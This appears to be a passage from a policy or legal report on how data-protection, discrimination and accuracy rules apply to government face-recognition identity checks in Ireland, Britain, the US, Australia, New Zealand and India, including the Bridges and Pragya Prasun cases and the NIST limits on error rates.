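A central database doesn't always make a design unlawful, as the second design shows. If each passenger holds the only key to their template, a thief who copies the database can't read the templates, and the airport can't search them without the passengers' help. In the last two designs, one breach could expose everybody's templates, and people can't change their faces as they would a password. The board also thought airports could achieve a similar result less intrusively, so the convenience of walking through without a phone or card didn't justify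 the extra risk.

The opinion assumes that passengers have chosen to enrol, and it doesn't decide whether their consent is valid. It also doesn't cover border control or rule on public services. Its reasoning still applies well to a government that only wants to verify identity, since that government can compare a face with a passport chip and keep nothing. The reasoning doesn't help with searching for duplicates, because that search is impossible if each person holds the only key to their own template.

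### When consent can replace a law

A government that lacks a clear law may not be able to rely on consent instead. According to the GDPR's explanatory introduction, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the other party is a public authority. In *Schwarz*, the court said that passport applicants could not be deemed to have consented to fingerprinting, because people generally need a passport to travel outside the EU. It upheld the requirement because a law justified it.

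Someone who needs a welfare payment to pay the rent cannot freely consent to registration. The Irish department's guide warned that people who failed to register could be refused a new claim or lose an existing payment, though exceptions were possible, for example for people with profound disabilities. The department sensibly relied on its public task rather than on consent.

Consent can work if people can refuse the face check and still get the same service through a real alternative, and if they can later withdraw their consent. The Irish regulator told the committee that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so an agency that relies on consent has to be able to delete the template and keep providing the service.

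An agency cannot rely on consent for a search meant to catch people who register twice, because those people would refuse. It can offer face verification as a convenience, but to search everyone for duplicates, it needs a law that makes the search compulsory.

Voluntary use can also become compulsory in practice. Farries warns that banks, landlords and employers may come to treat the Irish card as the easiest or preferred proof of identity, and that people will feel pushed to use it if other documents take longer or raise suspicion. The regulator agreed that the risk exists, although it had found nothing in the bill's outline that breached necessity or proportionality. It also saw a benefit for people who have no passport or driving licence, since the card is free.

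### New Zealand, Australia and the United States

New Zealand applies the necessity test before data is collected. Its Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which the Privacy Commissioner issued under the Privacy Act 2020, covers both public agencies and businesses. It took effect on 3 November 2025, and organisations that already used biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply.

Under the code, an organisation must show that the processing is effective for a lawful purpose and that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably achieve it. It must also put safeguards in place and judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, including any cultural effects on Māori. If it doesn't yet know whether a system works, it can run a limited trial, but the proportionality test still applies. The code doesn't generally require consent. This approach is sensible because it makes an agency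 answer in advance the questions that the Irish department couldn't answer satisfactorily years later. But other legislation can override the code's protections.

Australia has a law specifically for its photo-matching system, the Identity Verification Services Act 2023. It authorises a federal service that compares a person's photo with the one in government records, such as a passport photo. Organisations that use the service must sign agreements with privacy conditions and generally need the person's consent. The Act allows one-to-many searches only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. It is far more specific than the Irish Act, and Australians can learn from it what the government may do with their passport photos.

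The face service handled about 2.6 million transactions in the 2022–23 financial year, before the Act was passed. The separate service for checking document details handled more than 140 million in 2022. The Act requires annual reports on how the services are used and how accurate the face matching is. Most governments report less than this, although the accuracy figures again leave out people who give up before the matching stage.

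The United States has no general federal law on biometrics. Agencies rely on the statutes that set out their functions. Like the Irish Act, these often do not specify how identity must be checked. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to publish notices about their systems of records and to keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose. The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires privacy impact assessments. The public can learn a good deal from these documents, but an agency writes them itself, and no independent regulator has to approve the check. A system like Ireland's would therefore face a much weaker legal test in the United States.

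At the US border, the rules depend on citizenship. Congress has called for a biometric system to record foreigners' arrivals and departures, and a rule in force since 26 December 2025 lets the Department of Homeland Security photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave. The rule removed exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79. US citizens can decline the photo and have an officer check their passport by hand. The department says it deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours, but it can keep non-citizens' photos for up to 75 years.

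The rule counts permanent residents as non-citizens, although the Privacy Act protects them in the same way as citizens. A permanent resident who has lived in the United States for decades therefore can't refuse the photo, as a citizen can.

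## Discrimination law and binding accuracy rules

A government face check with a proper legal basis can still be unlawful if it works much worse for some groups than for others. In Britain, an unequal error rate can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The US Constitution generally doesn't prohibit unintended differences, and the federal rules that did have lost most of their force. Almost no law specifies how large a difference is too large.

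### Indirect discrimination

Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Software that applies one threshold to everyone is unlikely to do this. But the Act also bans indirect discrimination, which can arise from a rule that is the same for everybody. Under section 19, a claim succeeds if:

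- an organisation applies a provision, criterion or practice to everyone
- it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others
- it puts the claimant at that disadvantage
- the organisation can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The claimant doesn't have to explain why the disadvantage arises. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a promotion exam that ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often than others. The UK Supreme Court held that the difference in pass rates could support a claim even though nobody knew the reason for it. This helps people who challenge software, since they usually can't see how it works.

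### A photo checker in court

The BBC found that a photo checker flagged 22% of darker-skinned women's photos and 9% of lighter-skinned men's. In a discrimination claim based on these rates, the practice being challenged would be clear enough, because everyone who applies online has to pass the check or override its warning.

Choosing the groups to compare is harder, because those two groups differ in both skin tone and sex, while section 19 deals with one characteristic at a time. A claimant would probably have to compare people by race, which the Act defines to include colour, or by sex. The BBC's four groups were about the same size, so its figures average roughly 18.5% for darker skin and 11.5% for lighter skin, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 13.

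The difference also looks larger or smaller depending on whether the court compares rejections or passes. A group flagged 22% of the time is flagged 2.4 times as often as a group flagged 9% of the time, but its pass rate of 78% is still 86% of the other group's 91%. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines from 1978, a group's pass rate doesn't normally count as evidence of a discriminatory effect if it is at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. British law has no such cut-off, so a court could still find a disadvantage here.

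A court would also need to know how many of the flags were wrong. Suppose each group submits 100 photos and the checker flags every photo that breaks the rules. If four photos in each group break the rules, the checker wrongly rejects 18 of the first group's 96 compliant photos (19%) and 5 of the second's 96 (5%), so the flag rates of 22% and 9% understate the gap. If 16 of the first group's photos and 3 of the second's break the rules, it wrongly rejects 6 of 84 (7%) and 6 of 97 (6%), and the gap almost disappears.

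A wrongful flag may do little harm if the applicant can dismiss it and get the passport just as quickly. The court would therefore want figures for each group on delays and on how many people paid for another photo. The claimant must also have suffered the disadvantage personally, so someone whose photo was correctly flagged as blurred couldn't rely on errors that affected others.

The agency would then have to show that the checker is a suitable and reasonably necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, and getting usable passport photos is such an aim. Good average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the agency has to justify the disadvantage to the group. If a looser setting cut the flag rates to 8% and 6% and sent examiners only a few hundred more bad photos a week, the agency would have trouble defending the stricter one. Its defence would be much stronger if no available product did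 better and examiners cleared overrides within a day.

No court appears to have decided such a claim about the British photo checker.

### The duty to investigate bought software

Much of this evidence would have to come from the agency, which may never have collected it. The public sector equality duty in section 149 of the same Act partly addresses this by requiring public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups.

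The leading case on face recognition is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this, arguing that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased, though he didn't claim that it was.

A lower court said this argument had "an air of unreality" because there was no firm evidence of bias in the product. The Court of Appeal replied that this reasoning was backwards, since the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such information. An authority that lacks the information must take reasonable steps to get it before it adopts a policy and for as long as the policy continues, even if the policy is only a trial.

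The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The court said this was not enough because the duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions, people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and reviewing individual matches doesn't show whether the software is biased.

The force also relied on a police officer's count of 290 alerts, which he thought showed no bias. Of 188 alerts for men, 124 were false, and of 102 for women, 84 were false. About 98% of people in both the true and false alerts were white. But nobody knew who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert, so the force couldn't calculate error rates. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women had walked past, the false alert rate would have been 0.25% for men and 0.17% for women. With 80,000 men and 20,000 women, it would have been 0.16% for men and 0.42% for women.

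The supplier's evidence didn't help the force either. A manager at the company said that the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release details for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the force couldn't delegate its duty. An expert witness had argued that the force needed to know what was in the training data, but this would have been of limited use because a balanced training set doesn't guarantee equal error rates. An authority can learn more by running the software on suitable photos and counting the errors, which it can do without the supplier's confidential information.

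The equality duty applies to public authorities generally, and the law firm Capsticks' *Key court judgment for police services considering automated facial recognition technology* (2020) describes the case as relevant to the wider public sector. A passport office that buys a photo checker therefore can't just take the supplier's word that it is fair, or rely on examiners to correct its mistakes. The office is better placed to test for bias than the police were, because it holds the photos that passed as well as those that failed. If it lacks records of ethnicity, it could recruit volunteers for the test.

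The duty doesn't require equal results. An office that measured a gap, considered it seriously and launched the checker anyway could comply, although it would also have produced evidence for an indirect discrimination claim. The Home Office researched the effect of skin tone before it launched its checker. Under *Bridges*, its compliance would depend on how rigorously it considered the findings.

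### Intent and effect in the United States

American constitutional law is much less demanding. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an official act doesn't violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A year later, *Arlington Heights* confirmed that a claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), this means the government must have acted because of the effect, not just despite knowing about it. An American agency that launched a photo checker despite research showing problems for some groups would probably not violate the Constitution.

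Disparate impact rules don't require proof of intent. The most relevant ones for public services were issued under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination by state benefits offices and other bodies that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but Justice Department regulations also banned methods that had a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals couldn't sue to enforce those regulations, so enforcement depended on the federal government.

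In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate impact rules, according to Harvard EELP, a university law programme. On 10 December, a final rule from the Department of Justice (2025) removed the disparate impact test from the department's Title VI regulations. The department will no longer investigate disparate impact claims under those regulations, according to Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. Willett notes in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI* that the department skipped the customary public comment period.

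The Department of Justice argues that the old rules made funded bodies spend money investigating unintended effects, and then pushed them to take race into account to even out the results. British authorities have had to carry out similar investigations since *Bridges*. The objection to taking race into account is reasonable against separate thresholds for each racial group, but not against testing, since an agency that finds a gap can buy a better algorithm for everyone.

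The change left other departments' Title VI regulations in place, though the order directed the attorney general to start repealing those too, and to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. It also left the disparate impact rule that Congress wrote into employment law, but this doesn't help someone applying for benefits. Title VI never covered programmes that federal agencies run themselves, such as the tax agency's identity checks. In practice, a person who suffers racial discrimination from a public service's selfie check can do little under federal civil rights law unless they can prove intent.

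The Rehabilitation Act covers both federal agencies and the bodies they fund, and can require reasonable accommodations for a disabled person. Someone who can't pass a check because of a disability therefore doesn't need to show that error rates differ between large groups. India's Supreme Court has applied a similar principle to liveness checks.

### The Indian case about blinking

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at a bank branch. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reports that staff insisted she blink for the camera, which she couldn't do. She and other survivors went to court, and the judges heard their case together with one brought by Amar Jain, who is blind.

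In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025), the Supreme Court of India ruled on two petitions about "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks, phone companies and some government schemes use to verify identity. Acid attack survivors who had been unable to open bank accounts or buy SIM cards brought the first petition. They asked for other ways to prove that a live person was present, and for offline checks. Amar Jain, who is blind, brought the second. He described screens that gave no usable guidance on where to put his face, and random codes that he was supposed to read aloud. Both petitions relied on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016 and on the constitutional right to life and liberty.

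Several regulators replied that they had never made blinking compulsory. The central bank said that officials on a video call could ask varied questions instead, and the securities regulator listed nodding and facial expressions among the alternatives. The exclusion happened because nothing required branches to offer the other methods that the rules allowed. The telecoms department had also ended paper checks in January 2024, then restored them for disabled customers and some others that March, after Prasun complained.

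The court held that the petitioners had a statutory right to accessible checks and reasonable accommodations. It also found that digital access is part of the right to life and liberty, because people increasingly need it to obtain essential services. It was enough for the judges that the process required something the petitioners couldn't do, and they didn't ask for an error rate.

The court issued 20 directions. Among other things, regulators must:

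- have the central bank tell the firms it regulates to adopt liveness tests other than blinking
- keep a paper-based route for phone customers
- provide helplines for disabled people
- set up human review of rejected applications, with an officer who can override the software
- make firms undergo accessibility audits and involve blind people in testing.

These orders would meet several of the conditions for a real alternative route, but they set no deadlines. The override is for failures related to accessibility, so it wouldn't clearly help a woman without a disability whose face doesn't match when she collects her food ration.

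### Rules with numbers

The most detailed accuracy rules for online identity checks are in SP 800-63A-4, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's guidelines, published in July 2025. They set minimum requirements for federal agencies' online services, and so for companies that want to sell identity checks to those agencies. Other organisations may adopt them voluntarily, but running a selfie check doesn't by itself bind a state benefits office to them. They don't cover passport photo checkers. Kantara, a private certification body, has published criteria for assessing services against the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

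| Step | Limit on wrongful acceptance | Limit on wrongful rejection | Limit on group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated document check | 10% of fake documents | 10% of genuine documents | None |
| Liveness check | Less than 7% of attacks | None | None stated |
| Face verification | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | No group more than 25% worse than the overall rate |
| Search for duplicates | None | False hits in 1 in 1,000 searches | None stated |

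A service can therefore meet every numerical limit in the guidelines and still reject many honest people. If it rejects 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces, it turns away about 11% of honest users. Any failures at the liveness check, for which the guidelines set no limit, would add to that figure.

Providers must assess performance in realistic conditions and have independent bodies periodically test their recognition and attack detection algorithms, including across demographic groups. NIST requires them to publish the results, but allows a summary if it shows performance against the limits and across the groups tested.

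The 25% rule is unusual because it turns a fairness measure into a requirement. In NIST's example, if the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.6%, no group's may exceed 0.75%. The same limit applies to false matches, and providers can't meet it by using a different threshold for each group. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, but the list doesn't include ethnicity or region of birth. So an algorithm with many more false matches for East Asian people might pass, because skin tone wouldn't reliably identify them as a group.

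The rule can also favour the worse of two systems. Suppose the first system has an overall false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and a rate of two in a million for its worst-off group. It fails because that group's rate is twice the overall rate. A second system, with an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate of 1.2 in 10,000 for its worst-off group, passes, although that group's rate is 60 times that of the worst-off group in the first system.

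Small tests can't show whether a provider complies. In a group of 1,000 people, an FNMR of 0.6% means about six failures and a rate of 0.75% means seven or eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. A tester would need more than 10,000 people in each group for that difference to be twice the usual chance variation. Nearly every group could also look worse than average if the tester calculates the overall FMR from random pairs but the group rates from pairs of people of the same sex, age and origin.

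Most other rules, including the Equality Act, the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and the EU's passport regulation, set no maximum difference between demographic groups. Industry certification may not fill this gap. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which cover face checks for identity verification, make testing for such differences optional. A buyer who wants this test has to ask whether the supplier took it.

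### "High-impact" AI in US agencies

American agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It imposes extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or access to critical government services.

OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including searching for faces in public spaces and using biometrics to control access to online benefits systems. A selfie check for a benefits account is therefore normally on the list, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves verification off its high-risk list. OMB doesn't name passport photo checks, but a check that stops someone from applying might be covered as controlling the ability to apply for a critical service.

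An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why a particular use doesn't meet the definition. For example, it could argue that examiners decide passport applications and the photo checker only advises them. But human oversight doesn't automatically take a system out of the category, so the agency would have to show that the software's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive individual duties. Agencies must generally publish summaries of both kinds of exception, with their reasons.

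For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, have someone who didn't help develop the system review the assessment, and monitor the system for harm. If the supplier won't share its code or data, the agency must find another way to test, such as sending the supplier images and examining the results. The British court took much the same approach to commercial secrecy. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that don't comply, although limited pilots are exempt.

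The memorandum contains no error limits. It requires agencies to look for effects that may violate civil rights law, but if the law covers only intentional discrimination, an agency could measure a large gap between racial groups and conclude that it needn't act.

### What must happen after a failed match

Under the EU's passport regulation, Regulation 2252/2004, a failed biometric match does not by itself affect a passport's validity for crossing the EU's external borders. Officers can still question the traveller, examine the document more closely, or refuse entry for other reasons. The rule doesn't cover online services that use the same passport photo.

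For American online services, NIST requires providers to offer a way to resolve failed checks, make it easy to find and use, and assess whether it works. Staff who compare faces after an automated failure must have training and an annual assessment. But NIST recommends, and does not require, the most useful remedy, a "trusted referee" who can make a judgement about someone unable to complete the normal process. For high-impact AI, OMB requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, though only "when appropriate".

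Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars an organisation from leaving a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to software alone. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The exceptions are narrower for biometric data, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Stopping a welfare payment after a failed match would clearly have a significant effect. Sending a traveller from a border gate to an officer probably wouldn't, provided the officer really decides.

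Having a clerk make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid these limits. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. If an agency's staff stop payments whenever the software reports no match, that result may also count as an automated decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the general restriction on automated decisions but keeps tighter limits for those based on sensitive data, including biometrics. Someone who fails a selfie match therefore has more protection than someone whose passport photo is refused, because a photo compliance check doesn't normally use biometric data. If software alone refused a photo and the refusal had a significant effect, the applicant would still have the right to contest it and have a person intervene.
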